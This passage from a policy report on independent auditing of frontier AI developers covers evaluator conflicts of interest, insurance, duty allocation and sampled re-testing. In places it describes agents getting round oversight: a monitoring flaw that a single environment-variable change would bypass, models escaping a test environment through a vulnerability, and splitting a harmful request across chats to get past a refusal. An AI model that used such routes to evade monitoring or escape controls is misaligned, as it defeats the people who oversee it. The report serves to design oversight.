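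Apollo Research and Transluce don't seem to have said as clearly in public who pays for their work at OpenAI. Transluce's chief executive and a member of METR's policy staff both signed the Forum's letter in a personal capacity. Signing shows what they think evaluators should have, but it isn't evidence of what their own organisations have obtained.

Anthropic's arrangement with Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, fits the conditions least well. Anthropic pays for the work directly, though it says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. That looks like the "other significant commercial business" the letter rules out. The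 arrangement also seems to fall short of Anthropic's own test of independence. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, that test says evaluators shouldn't, for example, hold Anthropic's shares or receive funding from it.

Smaller commercial evaluators acknowledge the problem. Chowdhury told Fathom that being a purely independent evaluator is "nearly impossible" while the field is so undeveloped. She also said she always works with the client to define a good result. This makes sense when a carmaker wants to know whether its assistant distracts drivers, but it would let a developer of advanced AI help choose the question for an evaluation that others later rely on. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN said a "pay-for-play business" will always look partial, so accreditors should supervise evaluators.

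Some organisations that promote audits could also benefit from them. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, led by Miles Brundage, has received money from the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance business, and from non-executive employees of AI developers. Brundage expects insurers and large customers to create demand for audits. This doesn't refute his arguments, but readers should know about it.

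### Licensed verifiers or insurers?

Several American lawmakers want governments to license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to check developers against public safety standards. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire one. Connecticut has approved a pilot with up to five, and California's governor has signed a law creating a framework for them.

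*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay published by the Institute for Law & AI, opposes the way these schemes handle payment. Developers would typically select and pay their verifiers, so a verifier with a reputation for strictness could lose customers. Competition is meant to improve the verifiers' methods, but it could reward the most lenient verifiers instead. The essay proposes compulsory liability insurance, so that whoever judges a developer's risk loses money if they underestimate it.

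Insurers also compete for customers, and a developer would presumably still choose among them. But an insurer that overlooks a serious danger may have to pay for the damage, whereas a verifier may lose only its reputation or its licence. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) adds that insurers gain from making customers safer, because lower risks mean cheaper premiums and fewer claims. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist cite Philadelphia's first mutual fire insurer, founded in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick. Dattani has a commercial interest in the argument because he co-founded the AI Underwriting Company.

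Supporters of licensed verifiers reply that government can stop evaluators from competing to be lenient. Andrew Freedman leads Fathom, the non-profit that developed the model and helped draft the FRONTIER Act. He told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the large developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that the model separates the builder, the tester and the body that sets the standard. A developer could choose its tester but not the standard it has to meet.

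Gujarat's experience gives reason to doubt this reply. Its auditors had government licences, worked to public limits and risked disqualification for lying, yet they falsely passed 29 per cent of readings. Licensing seems to have achieved little because officials rarely checked the auditors' work. A state that licensed AI verifiers, repeated a sample of their tests and removed lenient verifiers could answer the institute's objection much better. It could also assign the verifiers, or pay them from a levy on developers, while keeping the licensing model.

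Insurers would face a similar problem. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers can't see how customers use and govern AI models, or confirm that the safeguards customers claim to have are real. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers couldn't verify their customers' security, so they could price the risk but not make customers reduce it. An insurer that can't inspect a developer might accept an evaluator's certificate instead. The evaluator might then check less thoroughly because it expects the insurer, whose money is at stake, to scrutinize the developer.

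### Losses larger than the insurer

Insurers also need many separate risks. *Investigating an insurance for AI startup* gives the example of an insurer with no reserves that charges £100 for a policy and has a 10 per cent chance of paying out £600 on each. It earns an average of £40 per policy. But with ten policies, two claims would bankrupt it, and there is about a 26 per cent chance of two or more. With 100 policies, it would take 17 claims to bankrupt it, and the chance of that many is about 2 per cent.

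That improvement depends on the claims being independent. Only a few developers build the most advanced models, and they use similar methods, so one unnoticed flaw could produce several claims at once.

An insurer's incentive to prevent losses is weakest for the largest ones, because it can lose only as much as it is able to pay, and it could compensate no one after a catastrophe that left no survivors. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, so the expected harm is $1 billion a year. An insurer that can pay at most $10 billion has an expected loss of only $10 million a year. If a safeguard costing $50 million a year would halve the danger, it would reduce the expected harm to society by $500 million a year but save the insurer only $5 million, so the insurer would have no financial reason to demand it.

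Insurance could still reduce extreme risks indirectly. A safeguard that stops a model from breaking into one company's computers might also stop a much larger attack, and insurers would have good reason to demand it just to avoid the smaller claims. They would have much less reason to pay for a safeguard that helps only in a catastrophe.

A proposal discussed by Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make developers share liability for one another's catastrophic failures. They might then form a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done, and would have reason to monitor their rivals. Developers would be unusually expert monitors, but they would have to let competitors see sensitive information. Their combined capital would be limited, and sharing losses could encourage deference. If six developers split losses equally, each would gain only a sixth of the savings from careful monitoring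 and might leave the work to the other five.

### Honest evaluators can still leave gaps

Changing who pays an evaluator affects whether it reports what it finds, but doesn't determine what it looks for. Gujarat's auditors measured a fixed list of pollutants, so even an honest auditor could have missed a poison that wasn't on the list. An AI evaluator with secure funding and no ties to the developer may not test for cyberattacks because it believes a government institute is doing so. Conversely, a contractor that depends entirely on the developer may test thoroughly because it knows nobody else will.

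Greater independence could make deference worse, because it gives people better grounds for relying on the evaluator. Suppose an evaluator covers half of a model's dangers and finds 60 per cent of those, while a regulator's spot checks find 50 per cent of all dangers. If their misses are independent, together they find 80 per cent of the dangers the evaluator covers and 50 per cent of the rest, or 65 per cent overall. A funding reform then raises the evaluator's success rate to 90 per cent, which reassures the regulator enough that it stops its spot checks. The share of all dangers found falls from 65 to 45 per cent.

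The AI Evaluator Forum's second condition, that developers admit several evaluators covering different risks, comes closest to addressing this. But the letter makes nobody responsible for comparing the evaluators' scopes and finding someone to examine whatever they all leave out.

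## Would giving each party its own duties solve the problem?

Assigning every danger to a named party would make it less likely to go unchecked because everyone believes somebody else is probably dealing with it, which is a common reason for such gaps. But an assignment can't cover a danger that nobody thought to list, and it can remove the second check that catches mistakes made by even a careful checker. A better arrangement would give each duty one owner and have somebody else repeat a small sample of the owner's work, chosen so that the owner can't predict which parts will be repeated. Most of the evidence for this arrangement comes from outside AI.

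### Four ways to divide the work

Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors examine developers while public bodies supervise the auditors. An auditor would verify a developer's safety claims and compare its practices with the law, industry standards and the company's own policies. Governments would set minimum requirements for auditors' independence and competence, accredit them, and penalise negligent or misleading work. Financial auditing already works this way. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly because governments struggle to recruit and keep the necessary specialists, and partly because a government that both regulated and audited AI would hold a great deal of power over it.

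If several firms share an audit, a lead auditor is responsible for all of it, including the scope and the conclusions. The lead auditor must also see the results of any separate review of the developer's computer security and make sure that the audit and the review don't both miss a danger. This rule addresses mutual deference more directly than anything else in the proposals. But the lead auditor's authority covers only the audit, so it doesn't extend to telling a government safety institute what to test.

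Brundage and colleagues define four grades of audit, which differ in how much the auditor takes on trust:

- In a limited audit, the auditor spends a few weeks or months on one system and accepts most of the company's statements. This might cost $300,000 to $600,000.
- In a moderate audit, the auditor spends months at the company, reruns a sample of its tests, and confirms that the model it examined is the one customers use. This might cost $1 million or more.
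- In a high-assurance audit, several auditors stay for years and can examine anything they choose.
- In a very high-assurance audit, the auditors also look for deliberate deception, for example through surprise inspections. Either of the two most demanding grades could cost several million dollars a year.

In January 2026 they judged the highest grade infeasible. They recommended limited audits as a minimum for advanced AI and moderate audits as a near-term goal for the leading developers. If auditors published the grade, a regulator would know roughly how much remained unverified.

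The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield would give private bodies a larger role. In her "regulatory markets", as the AI Frontiers essay summarises them, developers must buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses and holds to account. The government sets the safety outcomes, and the private regulators compete to certify that developers meet them. Supporters expect these verifiers to write better technical standards than an agency could, and to keep them current. In the FRONTIER Act's version, verifiers would also report to federal overseers.

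Developers would typically choose and pay these verifiers, which creates the risks discussed earlier. Even an honest verifier could miss a danger if it writes the technical standard it tests against, because its tests will probably omit whatever the standard omits.

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, addresses the narrower question of who should design the tests. It describes four approaches. A government safety institute can design a test alone, which suits classified subjects but costs a lot. The institute can also work with contracted experts, which adds their knowledge but takes time to coordinate. An institute or a developer can fund outsiders to design tests independently, which encourages new methods but gives officials less control over quality. Or the developer can design the test itself, which is cheap and uses its expertise, but it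 has an interest in a favourable result.

To choose an approach, officials would first ask who has the security clearance, model access, skills and money the work requires. Among those parties, they would look for one that is fast and independent enough, and consider whether a public body could tell if the test didn't work. For a test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, Thurnherr and colleagues conclude that government institutes should design the test themselves. For a test of whether a model makes public biological knowledge more useful to an attacker, they favor funding several outside groups, and perhaps also requiring developers to design tests that others can verify.

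This settles who designs a test, but not who must run it or act on the result. According to the same memo, interpreting a result correctly can require detailed knowledge of the test's design. A developer without that knowledge could run a secret government test badly and wrongly conclude that its model is safe.

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) divides duties inside a single company among three groups of staff, called "lines". Managers who build products also manage their risks. Risk specialists help the managers, monitor their work and challenge it. Internal auditors examine both groups and report to the board. At a medium-sized AI laboratory, the researcher leading each project would be responsible for its risks, and an executive such as the chief scientific officer would have ultimate responsibility.

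The model is common in other industries. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors from 166 countries, 75 per cent of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. Yet Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. He reports a criticism from Davies and Zhivitskaya that comes close to describing mutual deference: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Zhivitskaya also warns that risk specialists may not realise they see only what the product managers choose to show them. Three groups of overseers therefore aren't enough if they all depend on the same selected evidence.

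| Proposal | Who does the checking | Who sets the standard | Who acts on a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI auditing | Private auditors, with one lead auditor answerable for each audit | Public bodies set rules for auditors; law, industry practice and company policies apply to developers | Developer; public bodies penalise bad auditors |
| Regulatory markets | Private verifiers licensed by government | Government sets outcomes; verifiers work out technical details | Verifier can withhold certification |
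| Oxford Martin approaches | Left open | Whoever designs the test: an institute, an institute with contractors, an outside group or the developer | Left open |
| Three lines | Product managers, risk specialists and internal auditors | Board and management decide how much risk to accept | Management, under the board's oversight |

A developer could organise its own staff in three lines and also admit licensed auditors who use government-designed tests. But each addition creates another boundary across which somebody has to pass information.

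### When nobody acts on a finding

Dividing up the checks does little about the form of deference in which an overseer finds a problem and leaves it for somebody else to fix. Charnock and colleagues consider four arrangements for findings by evaluators who work inside a developer:

- **No formal route.** The evaluator reports to the developer, which responds as it sees fit. METR's March pilot at Anthropic seems to have worked this way. Anthropic fixed one monitoring bug within 24 hours, but METR's public report describes no procedure for a case in which the company refused.
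- **A named senior employee.** Someone such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer must review the findings and is accountable for the response. This is easy to set up, but the employee may want to play down bad news or lack the authority to delay a product.
- **The board or a similar body.** Examples include OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Such a body can help if management doesn't respond, provided it is independent and has the power to compel action.
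- **A government body.** The evaluator sends officials a largely unredacted report. Some agencies can investigate or order changes, but developers may be less willing to admit evaluators who might report them.

The paper recommends sending every finding to the named employee, and serious or unresolved ones to the board. It would add a government body later for cases where the company's own governance has failed. It doesn't specify how serious a finding must be to go further.

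An escalation ladder can itself create deference. An evaluator may feel that it has done its duty by telling the employee, while the employee assumes that the evaluator will go to the board if the matter is important. If nobody fixes the problem, the evaluator may not find out until its next visit.

One remedy would be to treat silence as a refusal. The employee might have ten working days to fix the problem, commit to a date for fixing it, or decline in writing with reasons. If the employee did none of these, the finding would go to the board automatically. Under this rule, the internal team in the invented release described earlier could have set aside the institute's finding only by explaining why or letting it go to the board.

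The escalation route also has to end with someone who has the power to act. An agreement that sent findings to CAISI, for example, would also need to name a regulator or oblige CAISI to inform one. Charnock and colleagues also want individual evaluators to be free to report serious dangers to the authorities without retaliation, which matters most when the agreed route has failed.

### An isolated cyber test, duty by duty

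Suppose a developer hires a testing company to run a hacking exercise that must have no connection to the internet. The four duties from the failed tests of 2026 each need an owner, and somebody also has to warn the people affected. One way to allocate these duties would be:

| Duty | Owner | Verifier and direct evidence | Message that must arrive | Who can stop the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seal the network | Testing company's network engineer | Developer's security engineer tries to reach an outside server from the model's machine | Dated result of every attempt, with the network settings | Security engineer, by refusing to start it |
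| Tell the model the truth | Developer's test designer | Testing company's exercise lead compares the final prompt with the connection results and looks up every name and address in it | Approval of that exact prompt; any edit cancels it | Exercise lead, by refusing to start it |
| Watch the run | Developer's duty monitor | Exercise lead plants a fake sign of outside traffic in the live log and times the response | Alarm to duty staff at both companies, who must acknowledge it | Monitor, without asking anyone |
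| Shut it down | Testing company's duty engineer | Monitor orders a stop in a rehearsal and sees all activity cease | Order to stop, then confirmation that the machines are off | Duty staff at either company; restarting requires both |
| Warn others | Testing company's incident manager | Developer's incident manager sees the notices and the replies | Notice to anyone the model reached and to other customers using the same environment | Incident manager, who also suspends those customers' runs |

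The security engineer has to use the machine and settings that the model will use. She would try to contact an outside server by domain name, by IP address, and through any route that the exercise provides for downloading software. The developer would own the server, which would log every connection it received, so she wouldn't have to rely on an error message from the test machine. She would repeat the check whenever anyone changed the settings, and at least once during a long run.

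This allocation removes several assumptions. The developer no longer takes the testing company's word that the network is closed, and the testing company knows what the developer has told the model. If nobody is watching the log, the planted alarm will reveal it. Whoever sees an attack can stop it without first working out whose job that is. Because one person can stop a run but only both companies together can restart it, false alarms will waste some runs, but that is much less harmful than attacking a real company.

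In a sealed exercise, no outside traffic should get through, so any that does is a good reason to stop the run. False alarms would be a serious problem if the monitor looked for attacks instead, because the exercise asks the model to attack. Among Anthropic's 141,006 runs, an alarm that wrongly stopped 1 per cent of the harmless ones would have interrupted about 1,400 to catch, at best, the six that went wrong. With either kind of monitor, somebody has to be on duty to respond, and covering a single 34-hour run would take five eight-hour shifts.

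The connection test shows that ordinary routes are closed, but a capable model may find an unusual one. Charnock and colleagues recount that OpenAI's models escaped in July by exploiting a vulnerability in their test environment. The allocation also assumes that verifiers check the work before they approve it, which QinetiQ did not do for the Nimrod. A planted fault can test whether the monitor is paying attention, and the companies could test the security engineer in the same way by occasionally leaving a harmless connection open for her to find.

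The table is also based on the assumption that the developer was right to want a sealed test. Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately opened the network for its own exercise in July, so a duty to seal it would not have applied. Someone would instead have needed the duty of deciding before each exercise whether the access that had been safe for earlier models was still safe.

### What falls between separate duties

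In this example every owner has a verifier. It would take less work to drop the verifiers and divide the duties so that no two parties examined the same thing.

Giving each party its own duties would make omissions easy to attribute. A table of duties would show which ones had no owner before testing began, and investigators would know whom to ask after an accident. Each owner would also have nobody to defer to, because nobody else would be checking the same thing. Some evidence suggests that personal responsibility improves work. Brundage and colleagues cite research in financial auditing that found better results when lead auditors had to sign their findings. Because few people can test advanced models well, it also makes sense to avoid having two teams do the same job.

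But a danger can arise between two duties even when both owners do their work. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR found an example during its pilot at Anthropic. The company's monitoring covered only traffic that another component had labelled as coming from Claude Code, its coding agent. An agent could get a different label and bypass the monitoring by changing a single environment variable, a setting that a program reads as it runs. Someone responsible only for the monitor could have tested it on all the traffic it received and found nothing wrong. METR thought the flaw would have been very hard to notice without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

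Brundage and colleagues describe several ways reviewers can assess one part of a system correctly but misjudge the whole. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in one chat may still help if a user spreads the request over several. A developer may protect its public service well but leave the model easy to steal from its internal systems. If one evaluator were responsible for the public service and another for the model's behaviour, both could give favourable reports, and neither would have checked whether the model could be stolen. Leplat's steelworks study suggests that such problems also occur outside software.

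Complete separation also means that if the party responsible for a subject misses something, no other party has a reason to look for it. METR found the error in Anthropic's staff survey by questioning work Anthropic had already done. If the two organisations had strictly divided their subjects, reading the survey would not have been part of METR's role.

Assigned duties also go out of date. A developer has many versions of its models in use at once, including internal research models and variants for particular customers. Connecting a new tool or relaxing a filter can change what a system can do, even if the model stays the same. If the parties revise their list of duties every three months and the developer makes two important changes a month, it will make six changes between revisions. Thurnherr and colleagues acknowledge that the right allocation will change as new risks and methods appear,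 and advise public bodies to keep reviewing it.

Tying duties to versions would help. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to name the model, safety settings and form of release it covers, and to become invalid when something important changes. A developer could apply the same rule to its list of duties, so that no new tool or feature went live until someone had taken responsibility for testing it with everything already there. That person could still overlook a combination, but someone would at least be assigned to look.

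### Overlap on purpose

Several parties could also address gaps by examining the same danger and saying publicly where they disagree, as the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions would allow. If readers can compare two evaluators' answers to the same question, both evaluators have a reason to be careful, because missing a danger that the other finds could embarrass them publicly.

A published disagreement also shows officials what to investigate. If one evaluator calls a risk low and another says the tests were too weak to support any conclusion, a regulator learns more than it would from a joint statement that the evidence is "broadly reassuring".

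Overlap makes the system depend less on any single organisation. In the high-assurance audits that Brundage and colleagues describe, several accredited auditors examine one developer, and readers need only assume that at least one is honest and competent. In the most demanding audits, the teams would share no dependencies. Thurnherr and colleagues worry that a government institute could become a "single point of failure" if it lost its funding, and would like more outside groups to be able to do the same work.

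Charnock and colleagues also suggest publishing unresolved disagreements, but they mean those between an evaluator and the developer. METR's objections to Anthropic's risk reports are an example. They show that a developer can tolerate public criticism from an evaluator it works with, but they reveal little about how evaluators would treat one another. In a small field, an evaluator might hesitate to criticise a group it expects to work with next year.

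Evaluators who read one another's drafts may also settle on a common view before they publish anything. In the inspection experiments described earlier, people were sometimes less careful when they could see a reliable colleague's results, so each evaluator should record its conclusion before seeing the others'. Even then, a developer could quote only the most favourable conclusion. And if all the evaluators had studied the same documents, their agreement could reassure readers more than it should.

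The biggest objection to overlap is that it takes effort away from other dangers. Suppose a model has 20 dangers, a developer can pay for 20 tests, and each test has an 80 per cent chance of finding the danger it was designed to find. Testing for every danger once would find 16 on average. Testing for ten twice would find 9.6, because nobody would test for the other ten. Repeating a test therefore makes most sense once every known danger has had one good test. An exception might be a danger so serious that missing it one time in five is unacceptable.

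### One owner and a surprise re-test

A compromise is to make one party accountable for each duty and have another party repeat a few of the checks, without the first party knowing which ones.

If a second party repeats only some of the owner's checks, the owner has little reason to relax. When one check in ten is repeated, the owner knows that the other nine depend entirely on its own work. When every check is repeated, the owner can always hope that the second party will catch any mistakes. The second party might also be tempted to defer to the owner, so it shouldn't see the owner's results until it has recorded its own.

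Checking a small sample of duties at each audit usually exposes habitual neglect within a few audits, but often misses a single lapse. Suppose a re-tester picks two of an owner's 20 duties at random each time, and always notices if the owner has neglected either. If the owner neglects five duties every time, the re-tester has about a 45 per cent chance of catching this at the first audit and a 91 per cent chance over four audits. If the owner neglects only one duty each time, the chance over four audits is 34 per cent. She could improve her odds of catching the most dangerous neglect by sampling those duties more often, as long as every duty could still be selected.

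Parts of this arrangement already appear in the proposals. In a moderate audit, the auditors rerun a sample of the developer's own tests. Brundage and colleagues also want a public oversight body to check the auditors, and suggest it might have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. The owner shouldn't draw the sample of its own work, so that body could draw it by lottery after the owner had reported its results.

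The direct cost of re-testing a few duties could be modest. If a $1 million audit covered 20 duties of equal effort, repeating two of them would cost about $100,000. The actual cost would be higher because the second team would need time to learn the developer's systems. Good re-testers would also be hard to find, since they need much the same skills as the people they check.

Surprise visits cost more than scheduled ones. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer would have to keep staff, equipment and access ready, and might have to pause or alter a large training run. They also doubt that surprise adds much when the developer couldn't easily manipulate the evidence in advance. It would therefore be sensible to reserve surprise visits for checking things that staff could quickly change beforehand, such as network settings and permissions. Evaluators who work inside the company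 could make these checks more cheaply because they already have passes and laptops.

The best experimental support for unannounced checks comes from the surprise backchecks in Gujarat, although they were only one part of the reforms there. Nuclear, food and drug inspectors also make unannounced visits, which shows that the practice is workable but doesn't show how many faults it prevents.

Schuett reports weaker evidence from internal auditing. In a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited business units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. The survey recorded managers' impressions rather than measuring risk, and the audits were ordinary ones, not surprise audits. None of this evidence shows how well the compromise would work in AI.

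Checking a sample of listed duties also can't reveal one that nobody listed. It would help to make the developer responsible for every danger that no agreement assigns to someone else. The developer is the only party that can see all the changes to its models, and this rule would stop it from treating a gap between two contracts as somebody else's problem. An outsider such as the lead auditor should still compare the list with what the evaluators and government institutes have agreed to cover, because the developer may not notice its own omissions.

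Re-testers could also spend part of their time testing whatever they liked. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to change the scope as they go, because important problems may emerge only during the work. In the invented release, a re-tester with a free day might have spread some biology questions over several conversations and discovered that the model's notes brought the answers together. But a table of duties can't guarantee that she would think of trying this.
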